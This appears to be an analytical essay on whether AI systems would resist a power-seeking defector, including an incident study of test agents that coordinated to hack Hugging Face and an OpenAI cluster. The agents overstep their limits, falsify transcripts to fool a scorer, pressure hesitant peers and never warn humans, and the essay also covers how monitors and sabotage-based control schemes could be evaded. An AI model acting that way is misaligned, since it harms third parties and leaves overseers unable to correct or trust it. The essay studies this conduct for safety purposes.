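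OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes more dissent. It reports that "some agents" walked away and that some took destructive action to stop others from transferring private data, which is the closest thing to active resistance in either account. But OpenAI doesn't say how many agents did this, whether the action worked, or how the other agents responded. The two accounts may not conflict, because Wijk and colleagues never searched all the transcripts specifically for refusals, and the one case they give doesn't show how many there were.

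Agents also restrained each other on particular points. One wanted to email the owner of a private dataset to ask for access, and first asked the board for consent. Another vetoed the email as social engineering (manipulating people to get into a system), and the first agent dropped the idea. Judging by its name, the agent that objected was the one that had found the Hugging Face credentials, so it was willing to help break into the company but not to send one of its users a misleading email.

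Vetoes could only work if other agents had time to use them. In one case an agent proposed a risky step, gave its peers about 40 seconds to object, and went ahead when nobody did. Pressure from peers could also overcome an agent's doubts. OpenAI describes an agent that stopped because it thought it should not harm real infrastructure. Another agent then posted a go-ahead with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent continued.

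### No agent warned a human

Wijk and colleagues searched all the transcripts for agents that considered telling a human what the others were doing. They found between three and six, and none of them sent a warning. One noticed exposed credentials but decided that reporting them was not its task. Another asked itself, "We can notify? No user." The agents didn't look for a way to report, even when they remarked that they had none. Some instead raised their concerns on the message board, with the same agents that were breaking the rules. One of them called for urgent containment after seeing a private key in the logs.

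About 95 per cent of the agents involved in the attack were copies of a single internal research model, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol. They also read one another's messages, so their decisions were not independent. If about 1,300 agents had decided independently and none had sent a warning, we could be 95 per cent confident that fewer than one in 400 such agents would send one. If their choices were so alike that they amounted to only ten independent cases, the true rate of warnings could be as high as 26 per cent.

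The agents also had no easy way to report. An employee who finds a crime at work can usually call someone, but these agents were in test environments with no human to talk to. Their silence shows that agents with no instructions to report, and no obvious way to do so, didn't make a special effort to find one. It is weaker evidence about agents that have a reporting channel and know that humans want them to use it.

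### Agents that volunteered

The agents were much more willing to make sacrifices for one another. Several of the group's projects required an agent to try something that might ruin its own exercise so the others could learn from the result. Some agents volunteered, and others agreed when asked. In one early case, an agent announced that it would run a dangerous test and report back, but its transcript ended soon after. Within minutes, the others concluded that the loss was permanent and warned everyone not to repeat the test.

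Some agents were less willing. One promised to run a test and then tried to put it off for two hours. Another agent told it to keep its promise because the result would save hundreds of others, and the reluctant agent appears to have given in. The agent that first proposed one type of experiment abandoned its own attempt minutes before finishing. It estimated that the attempt had an under 5 per cent chance of helping and that the risk to its exercise was perhaps more than 20 per cent.

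Wijk and colleagues noticed no free riding, although agents did prefer work that would also help with their own exercises. This seems to contradict the theory of volunteering, in which each member of a large group leaves the risk to someone else. But the evidence is limited, because the investigators searched for agents that helped their peers but not for agents that avoided helping.

Many volunteers also had little to lose. Some were about to run out of computing budget, and recruiters on the board looked for such agents. Others believed the scorer would fail them anyway, because they had already seen the answer in a forbidden way. Suppose an experiment would raise the chance of passing by one percentage point for each of 300 peers, or three extra passes on average. An agent with a 5 per cent chance of passing gives up only a twentieth of a pass on average, so it should volunteer if it values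 a peer's pass at even 2 per cent as much as its own. An agent with a 90 per cent chance would have to value a peer's pass at 30 per cent as much.

A rival that resists a bid for power early is more like the second agent, since it still has most of its resources and could lose them in the fight. By the time it has as little to lose as the first agent, the defector may be too strong to stop.

In this case, the willingness to volunteer also strengthened the group that was breaking the rules. If a defector consists of many copies with a common aim, the copies may share risks readily, while its rivals have different owners and goals and each wait for another to act. Counting the systems on each side would then overstate the rivals' strength.

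### Ten weeks from the first note to recognition

People at OpenAI had several chances to notice what was happening. Most of the dates in the table come from OpenAI's technical report on the incident.

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What people noticed or did |
|---|---|---|
| 12–13 May | One left a note asking others for a missing file, and more notes followed | No recorded response |
| About 26 May | Some reached the internet without permission | An internal team saw this and saw an agent using the message board |
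| 26–27 June | They gained administrator access to the service that held the board | A monitoring tool raised an alert, but on-call staff advised that the test need not stop |
| 4–6 July | Their heavy use made the service crash | OpenAI repaired the service, which also wiped the board |
| 7–8 July | They began exchanging messages again | OpenAI restarted the tests on 7 July |
| 11–13 July | About 700 attacked Hugging Face | Hugging Face cut off their access on 13 July |
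| 13–19 July | They turned to OpenAI's own systems | Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, without knowing whose agents were responsible |
| 19–21 July | They gained control of an OpenAI computing cluster | An alert on 19 July led OpenAI to connect the two incidents on 20 July and announce its role the next day |

The discovery that OpenAI's agents had carried out the attack came ten weeks after the first note and about eight weeks after someone at OpenAI first saw the message board. The company had the evidence it needed before then. The staff who investigated the June alert knew that agents were using an improvised board, but the leaders who handled the July outage did not know that it existed or did not grasp its significance.

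Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) quotes OpenAI's admission in the technical report that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response." OpenAI wrote in its shorter account that these signals should have triggered one.

The repairs delayed the agents only briefly. The first agents in the investigators' records started running at about 21:00 on 7 July, and by 17:00 the next day some were communicating again on a new board. An agent that didn't know about this board then started another, which became the main one. 53 agents had posted there within three hours of its first message. OpenAI had closed the route that the agents had been using but left them with the same impossible exercises and the same reasons to look for help. It had also trained the research model during the weeks when the earlier board existed.

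In the ten-rival example, an eight-week delay would lower the united rivals' chance of winning only from 95 to 94 per cent if it began at month 0, and from 71 to 65 per cent if it began at month 12. But the attack on Hugging Face grew from a handful of agents to hundreds in well under a day. A group's power does not necessarily increase in proportion to its numbers, but one that can recruit this fast could grow a great deal before a weeks-long investigation finished.

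OpenAI says its current monitoring, in which AI reads the agents' reasoning, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. It had not used such monitoring on these tests. The claim is plausible because the agents discussed the attack openly in their reasoning. But OpenAI improved its monitors using what it learned from the incident, so catching the same incident is an easy test. A rule-breaking agent that expected someone to read its reasoning might also be more careful.

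### How reliable is the investigation?

OpenAI set the scope of the outside investigation and could remove non-public information from the published version. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked the investigators to examine only 7 to 13 July. Wijk and colleagues say the formal scope began on 26 June, but nearly all their data dates from 7 July or later. They could not examine how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. They took no payment but used about $400,000 of free computing credits. They acknowledge that their wish not to discourage companies from inviting outsiders in affected some of their drafting judgements.

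Agents had altered at least 96 transcripts, about 7 per cent, to include false records of what an agent did. Every case found was a small test, apparently meant to prepare a way of fooling the scorer rather than to deceive humans. The investigators can't rule out larger undetected changes. The findings about motives and hesitation are probably more reliable, because they rest on the agents' recorded reasoning, and the investigators found no sign that agents had tried to manipulate it.

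A bigger problem is that the investigators relied on AI to analyse the transcripts. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens (a token is a word or part of one), far more than three people could read in six days, so copies of GPT-5.6 Sol did most of the reading. This model had taken part in the attack. It made mistakes that the investigators missed for some time, and it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. In one case it failed to make clear that an agent had behaved deceptively. Wijk and colleagues found no specific lies in its analysis but aren't confident that they would have noticed any.

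The model could therefore have missed some agents that thought about warning a human. It is less likely that an agent sent a warning that went unnoticed, since a warning would probably have left a trace outside the transcripts, and OpenAI's account of how it discovered the incident doesn't mention one. The participation figures also seem fairly reliable, because the final set of transcripts covers a little over 90 per cent of what happened on the board. An early selection of 285 transcripts covered only about 30 per cent of the agents' activity related to the attack.

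### No power bid, and no rivals

None of these agents was trying to take power from the others. They came from one developer, had nearly the same goal, and expected to benefit if the attack succeeded. According to the hopeful argument, AI systems will resist a defector because they would lose if it won. For most of these agents, L was zero or less in the earlier notation, so they had no selfish reason to resist. Their failure to resist is not evidence that real rivals would stand by.

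The incident counts more heavily against two other hopes. One is that AI agents will report serious wrongdoing simply because they recognise it as wrong. Many of these agents recognised it, and none reported it. The other is Drexler's hope that designers can readily prevent collusion. The incident counts against this because OpenAI had meant to isolate these agents, though the agents were nothing like the diverse systems with opposed roles that Drexler recommends.

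The models were also trained and run in unusual ways. OpenAI had trained the research model to be persistent and to work with other agents, and ran both models without many of the safeguards it uses for customers. In a later test, OpenAI found that a model's tendency to break into infrastructure during ExploitGym could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with ChatGPT's instructions and software. That test did not measure whether the model would report its peers. Other companies may have the same problem. Wijk and colleagues mention reports of improvised message boards among other companies' agents, and Axios notes that Anthropic and Meta have since disclosed that their models hacked real systems during testing.

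### Agents with opposed goals

Games are closer to a contest between rivals, because the players want different things. In O'Neill and colleagues' conquest game, the agents readily promised troops to their opponents, which would be a worrying habit if one of those opponents were about to become unstoppable. The better Werewolf players did turn against the hidden enemy, but a player gives up very little by voting.

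Neither those games nor the Hugging Face incident shows whether an AI agent would give up something of its own to stop a leader whose power compounds. The ten-rival example could test this directly. Ten agents, built on models from different developers and each with its own goal, would face an eleventh player whose power grew like the defector's. An agent would lose 8 points by resisting, and the other numbers would also be the same as before.

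If agents behave as the waiting contest predicts, nobody will resist in 86 per cent of the games, or about 17 out of 20. If they are as ready to volunteer as the people in Kopányi-Peuker's larger groups, at least one agent will resist in almost every game. Twenty games would be enough to tell these results apart. Repeating the test with ten copies of one model would show how much the diversity of the rivals matters. Giving half the groups a clearly marked way to alert a human referee would help show whether the agents at OpenAI kept quiet because they had no easy way to report or because they did not want to.

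## Can rivals commit in advance to act early?

Rivals that expect to hesitate once a bid for power has begun could commit beforehand to resisting it. States have done this for centuries through alliances, and AI companies have made weaker promises about their own systems. Pacts among AI systems to resist a defector remain hypothetical.

As before, a lone rival has reason to resist only if b × r × L ≥ c. An agreement can lead to earlier resistance by raising b, the rival's belief that it faces a bid, or r, the amount by which its resistance raises the chance of stopping one. It can also do so by lowering c.

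### Pledges and shared costs

A conditional pledge raises r. Each rival promises to fight, but the promise binds only once a set number have signed. Treaties often contain such a clause. The Paris Agreement, for example, took effect only after at least 55 countries, producing at least 55 per cent of the world's greenhouse gas emissions, had joined. A rival whose signature completes the number commits the whole coalition to fight. The table applies this to the ten-rival example with a cost of 8, for a rival whose refusal would stop the pledge from taking effect.

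| Signatures needed | Signing worthwhile from month | Signatories' chance of winning then |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no pledge) | 12.0 | 20% |
| 2 | 5.7 | 60% |
| 3 | 4.5 | 73% |
| 5 | 3.7 | 84% |
| 10 | 3.2 | 92% |

Most of the improvement comes from the first few signatures. At a cost of 20, a group of two rivals would never sign, but a group of five would sign at about month 11, with a 60 per cent chance of winning.

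It is hard to choose the right number of required signatures. Requiring all ten gives every rival a veto, as in Park and Tegmark's model. If five are enough, a sixth signature at month 3.7 would gain the signer only 0.2, so every rival would prefer to be one of the five that don't sign, and the rivals would again wait for one another, this time to sign.

The pledges also have to take effect together, or each may wait for another, as the promises to Czechoslovakia did in 1938.

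Rivals can lower c, the cost of going first, by sharing it. If all ten split the cost of 8 equally, the one that fought would bear only 0.8 and would have reason to attack at month 0. Britain's £5 million for its allies in 1814 had a similar purpose. But at month 0 there is a 95 per cent chance that the system is harmless, so a common fund would need a standard of proof before it paid for an attack.

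Rewards and protection for the first resister also lower c. In the earlier example, a rival that attacks at month 8 expects to lose 8.3, of which 8 is blame for attacking a system that may be harmless. At month 16 it expects to lose 7.7, of which 5.7 is retaliation. This suggests that a promise to defend the first resister helps mainly after the coalition's best chance has passed. Protection from blame for honest mistakes would do more to encourage earlier resistance, though it would also make false accusations safer.

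### Treaties that help and treaties that harm

A penalty for staying out can have the same effect as a lower cost of joining. Che and colleagues add a collective-defence treaty to their bystander model, with a penalty γ for a victim that refuses to help the other. The bystander then joins if

γ > L(κ − φ),

where φ is its chance of being next and κ is its belief threshold. Suppose L is 100, κ is 50 per cent and an attack costs the attacker 0.5, which puts φ at 33 per cent. Without a treaty, three quarters of possible attackers strike the first victim, and a quarter attack both. A penalty above 17 unites the victims. No attacker could then gain enough to cover the cost of fighting both, so nobody attacks and nobody pays the penalty.

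The treaty works even if the bystander isn't convinced that it is in danger. Che and colleagues compare it to Article 5 of the NATO treaty, under which an attack on one member counts as an attack on all. But unlike their bystander, each of the ten rivals can benefit from the others' fighting without joining in. At month 8, a rival gains only 0.3 by joining nine others that will fight anyway, so the penalty for staying out would have to be nearly as large as the cost of joining, which is 8.

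Neutrality and non-aggression pacts can do harm. In the same model, suppose the attack cost is 0.25 and the victims' losses are measured on the same scale as the attacker's gains, so that L is 1. Without a pact, the victims would unite, so nobody attacks. If the bystander and the attacker sign a non-aggression pact, with a penalty of 0.1 for whichever side breaks it, the bystander's chance of being next falls from 60 to 45 per cent. Joining the fight would also break the pact, so the bystander's belief threshold for joining rises from 50 to 60 per cent. It stays out, the first victim surrenders, and 94 per cent of possible attackers strike. The pact also fails to protect the bystander, because 42 per cent of possible attackers go on to break it.

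Che and colleagues see a parallel in the German–Soviet pact of 1939, which made it easier to see the invasion of Poland as a limited conflict. Germany invaded the Soviet Union two years later. A defector might offer its strongest rivals something similar, such as a long supply contract with a heavy penalty for cancelling.

Protecting later victims can also leave the first one exposed. In the earlier example of a bystander with a fallback ally, even a chance of about 14 per cent that the ally would help is enough to keep the bystander out of the first fight. Che and colleagues find that this can happen even when all three could have resisted together from the start. They suggest that an aggressor might have expected NATO members to be less willing to fight for Ukraine because the alliance already protected them, though they don't claim that NATO's enlargement caused the Russian invasion. A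 defence pact among the five strongest AI companies could make them slower to help a sixth, so it matters whether the pact covers the most likely first victim.

### Tripwires and inspection

A tripwire is an event that the parties agree in advance to treat as grounds for a response. It can raise b by making evidence stronger. As the earlier example showed, a large computing contract proves little by itself. Suppose the rivals agree that every system must declare such contracts and let an inspector see what the machines are doing. If half of all defectors would hide a contract, but only 5 per cent of harmless systems would, discovering a hidden one raises the belief in a bid from 5 to 34 per cent, which is above the 24 per cent a lone rival needs at month 8 before acting. The rule has to be easy for honest systems to keep, or a breach will be weak evidence of a bid.

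AI companies already have a weaker kind of tripwire. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, sixteen of them promised to set limits on acceptable risk and not to develop or deploy a model they couldn't keep within those limits. Each company chose its own limits, and none promised to act against another.

A defector that knows the limit will stay just below it, but the limit may still slow it down. Suppose any system whose relative power grows by more than 10 per cent a month is inspected. A defector that would have grown by 19 per cent a month can avoid inspection by growing at 10 per cent, but the coalition's 80 per cent window then lasts almost 17 months instead of nine. A limit on relative power itself needs a wider margin, because a defector could wait just below it and then close the window with a sudden jump. If the limit is twice the power of one rival, a jump of only 25 per cent is enough,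 but if it is equal to the power of one rival, the defector has to grow by 150 per cent. Both limits work only if inspectors can measure relative power, and a defector could try to evade them by splitting its growth among several companies that each stay below the limit.

A public trigger reduces doubt about what the other rivals will do. If ten rivals each had an independent 90 per cent chance of noticing that the defector had crossed the line, all ten would notice only 35 per cent of the time. A single inspector with the same accuracy, who told everyone at once, could alert all ten 90 per cent of the time. If the announcement also obliges them to join, r rises for whichever rival goes first. At month 8, that rival's chance of winning rises from 33 to 83 per cent, and its expected gain from 6.7 to 16.7. But the inspector then becomes the obvious target for a defector, which could offer bribes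 or forge records.

### Threatening to disable the project

Hendrycks and colleagues propose a tripwire for states, which they call mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM. The name echoes mutual assured destruction, the Cold War standoff in which neither side dared to launch its nuclear weapons. The proposal works as follows:

1. Great powers watch one another's AI projects, at first through spying and later, if possible, through inspections.
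2. They make known which projects they would treat as a bid for dominance. Hendrycks gives the example of thousands of AIs doing AI research without human involvement.
3. If a rival goes ahead anyway, they disable its project. They start with covert sabotage and move up to open cyberattacks, physical attacks on data centres, and finally wider hostilities.
4. Because each state expects this, none makes the attempt.

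The proposal lowers c by preparing forms of attack that stop well short of war. It also relies on states with so much at stake that each would act without waiting for the others. It is mainly about states racing one another, but a project that might lose control of its AI would give them the same reason to act. The proposal would help much less against a defector that had already copied itself elsewhere.

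Nuclear deterrence relies on retaliation, and *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) shows how much depends on it. A nuclear first strike pays only if the prize is worth more than

(I + (1 − π)D) / π,

where π is the chance of destroying the enemy's weapons before they can be used, D is the damage from retaliation and I is the cost of the strike. With I = 1 and D = 100, the prize must exceed about 12 if the strike has a 90 per cent chance of success, and 910 if it has a 10 per cent chance. In a race to build AI that matches humans, the loser would have no such second strike.

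In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) respond to such comparisons by arguing that MAIM doesn't need retaliation. Rivals would disable the project before it succeeds, as the United States has tried to do with Iran's nuclear programme. This answers the objection, but it also makes MAIM a form of preventive action, with the same risk of attacking a threat that isn't there.

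Most of the dispute is about the red line. *Refining MAIM* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues that the point when research becomes fully automated is about the last moment to react. AI also speeds up human researchers gradually, so a state could approach the line without taking any single step that justified an attack. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, make the same point by contrasting this gradual progress with a missile launch, which is unmistakable.

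Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a vague line can still deter. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, and rivals seem reluctant to test how destructive it would have to be. Rivals could also use early, limited sabotage to show a state that it had gone too far. This argument is more convincing for one state than for a coalition, because a coalition's members may disagree about whether a vague line has been crossed, and any that would rather wait can use the vagueness as an excuse.

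Detection may also come too late. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) notes that spies can count chips and data centres but may miss a better algorithm. When the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, senior American officials said it had surprised them. A state that can't tell what its rival is doing might miss a real bid, sabotage an ordinary cloud-computing project, or strike first because it fears its rival is about to.

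Hendrycks and Khoja reply that these dangers come from the race itself and would exist without their proposal. They add that most projections put months or years between automated research and superintelligence. The first reply is fair but doesn't show that the threat would work, and the second depends on forecasts.

Inspections would help, but MIRI argues that the plan for getting them is circular. The threat of sabotage is meant to persuade a rival to admit inspectors, yet without inspectors a state may not know when to carry out the threat. The state could instead threaten something else the rival values, at the risk of a wider conflict. Hendrycks and Khoja think states can start with the spying and sabotage they are already capable of and add inspections later.

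Even a well-timed threat may fail to deter. Wildeford and Delaney point out that in 2018 the United States said it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons, which could deter China from attempting the sabotage. Hendrycks and Khoja also quote an objection from *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025) that a state loses its project just as surely by giving it up as by having it sabotaged, so it may have little to lose by carrying on. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that such a state would have to spend heavily on protection, and that its refusal to be open would reveal its intentions to rivals.

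MIRI doubts that sabotage could do more than delay a project. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's nuclear centrifuges, probably reached only 11 per cent of the centrifuges it could have reached. In war games about AI, the United States and China often sabotaged each other's projects, which slowed both projects without stopping them. A delay may be more useful than these examples suggest, since halving the defector's relative growth would double the time the coalition has to act. But if each side slows the other equally, their relative power doesn't change.

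In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney roughly estimates a 70 per cent chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone built superintelligence. If it did expect this, he puts the chance that China would sabotage American AI at 60 per cent, and if it did, the chance that the United States would back down at 60 per cent. Multiplying these gives about a 25 per cent chance that the threat delays AI development by at least six months. These are one person's judgements, but they illustrate how an outcome can be unlikely even when each step towards it is fairly likely.

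*Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that the threat works only if the main governments already believe in it, and that better chips and algorithms will probably make any such balance temporary.

### Agreements before deployment

MIRI would move the red line much earlier, to the manufacture of advanced chips or the concentration of computing power in data centres. Other states could monitor both more easily than research inside a company, but the earlier line would delay some of AI's benefits. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) suggests that states could also reduce their AI capabilities and infrastructure, so that any state that broke an agreement would need longer to reach a dangerous level.

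Limits on how fast a system can acquire new chips may help more than a one-off cut, because the window for resisting depends more on the defector's growth rate than on its starting power. Agreement should also be easier before anyone knows which system will pull ahead, when each party has as much reason to want protection from the others as to fear limits on itself. Once one system leads, it has a reason to refuse.

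Developers could write some of the terms into their AI systems. Delaney suggests that the United States could instruct its AI not to help overthrow foreign governments, and to block any successor without the same rule, though he doubts that it would restrict itself that much. A company could also require its AI agents to report bids for power and give them a way to do it, which OpenAI's agents lacked in July 2026. This would lower c for the mildest form of resistance. But the company would be making the promise rather than the AIs agreeing among themselves, and nobody knows whether an AI would follow that instruction when the bid came from a powerful peer.

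Some researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, would rely less on threats. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* proposes mutual restraint, assurances and resilience. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends that the United States prepare to withstand dangerous uses of AI whoever is ahead, without trying to win the race or slow it down.

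Resilience can weaken a rival's reason to resist. If it reduced each rival's loss from 100 to 50, the most a lone rival could gain by fighting would fall from 9.1 to about 4.6, so at a cost of 8 no rival would ever fight alone. That may be acceptable if the rivals really can live with a successful bid, but not if their defences only make them feel safer. Resilience that also slows the defector's growth or lowers its chance of winning would be more clearly useful.

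### Will they keep the promise?

A rival may sign a pledge and still prefer to break it, leaving the fighting to the others. One solution is for each signatory to deposit something worth about 8 with an outside party, which keeps the deposit if that signatory stays out of the fight. Companies could write this into a contract, and courts could enforce it unless the defector had become too powerful for them. States have no such court. They rely on reputation, or they station forces in an ally's territory so that an attack on the ally also hits their own troops.

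AIs might be better than either at committing in advance, if Yudkowsky and Soares are right that AIs could inspect each other's minds. Each could then check whether the others would really fight. But this ability is conjecture, and it would also make it easier for AIs to join a defector.

Making the response automatic removes the temptation to break the promise, but it makes false alarms more dangerous. Suppose a trigger monitors eleven systems, all still harmless, and each has a 1 per cent chance of setting it off in any month. The chance of at least one false alarm within a year is 73 per cent. Even at 0.1 per cent per month, it is 12 per cent. An automatic response should therefore be reversible, such as a temporary cut in computing power, with a separate decision before anything harsher. Waiting for that decision helps a real defector, but much less than if the rivals had to start negotiating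 from nothing.

### When the coalition is the danger

A coalition strong enough to stop a defector could also make its own bid for power. If the defector has twice the power of one rival, the coalition needs the combined power of eight rivals to beat it four times out of five. In the ten-rival example, that leaves two rivals outside the coalition, and the coalition could defeat them together just as reliably. *Against racing to AGI* raises a similar worry that MAIM might concentrate power and so help a small group take over with AI. A coalition of AIs might also see the humans who could switch off its members as the next threat.

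The coalition's members could reduce this risk by keeping their forces separate, letting outsiders join on equal terms and ending the coalition's authority after each case. These limits would also make the coalition slower and weaker. The alliance that beat Qin in 247 BC had a unified command, which is harder to arrange when members keep their forces separate.

Members could instead stay vulnerable to one another. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union limited their missile defences, so that each remained exposed to the other's weapons. Hendrycks and Khoja want states to avoid protecting their AI projects so heavily that rivals would see it as an escalation, and Delaney lists weaker cybersecurity among the policies that would suit a supporter of MAIM. Such vulnerability might discourage a grab for power between states that watch each other closely. But a weakness that lets a coalition's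 members disable one another's systems could also give a defector access to those systems.
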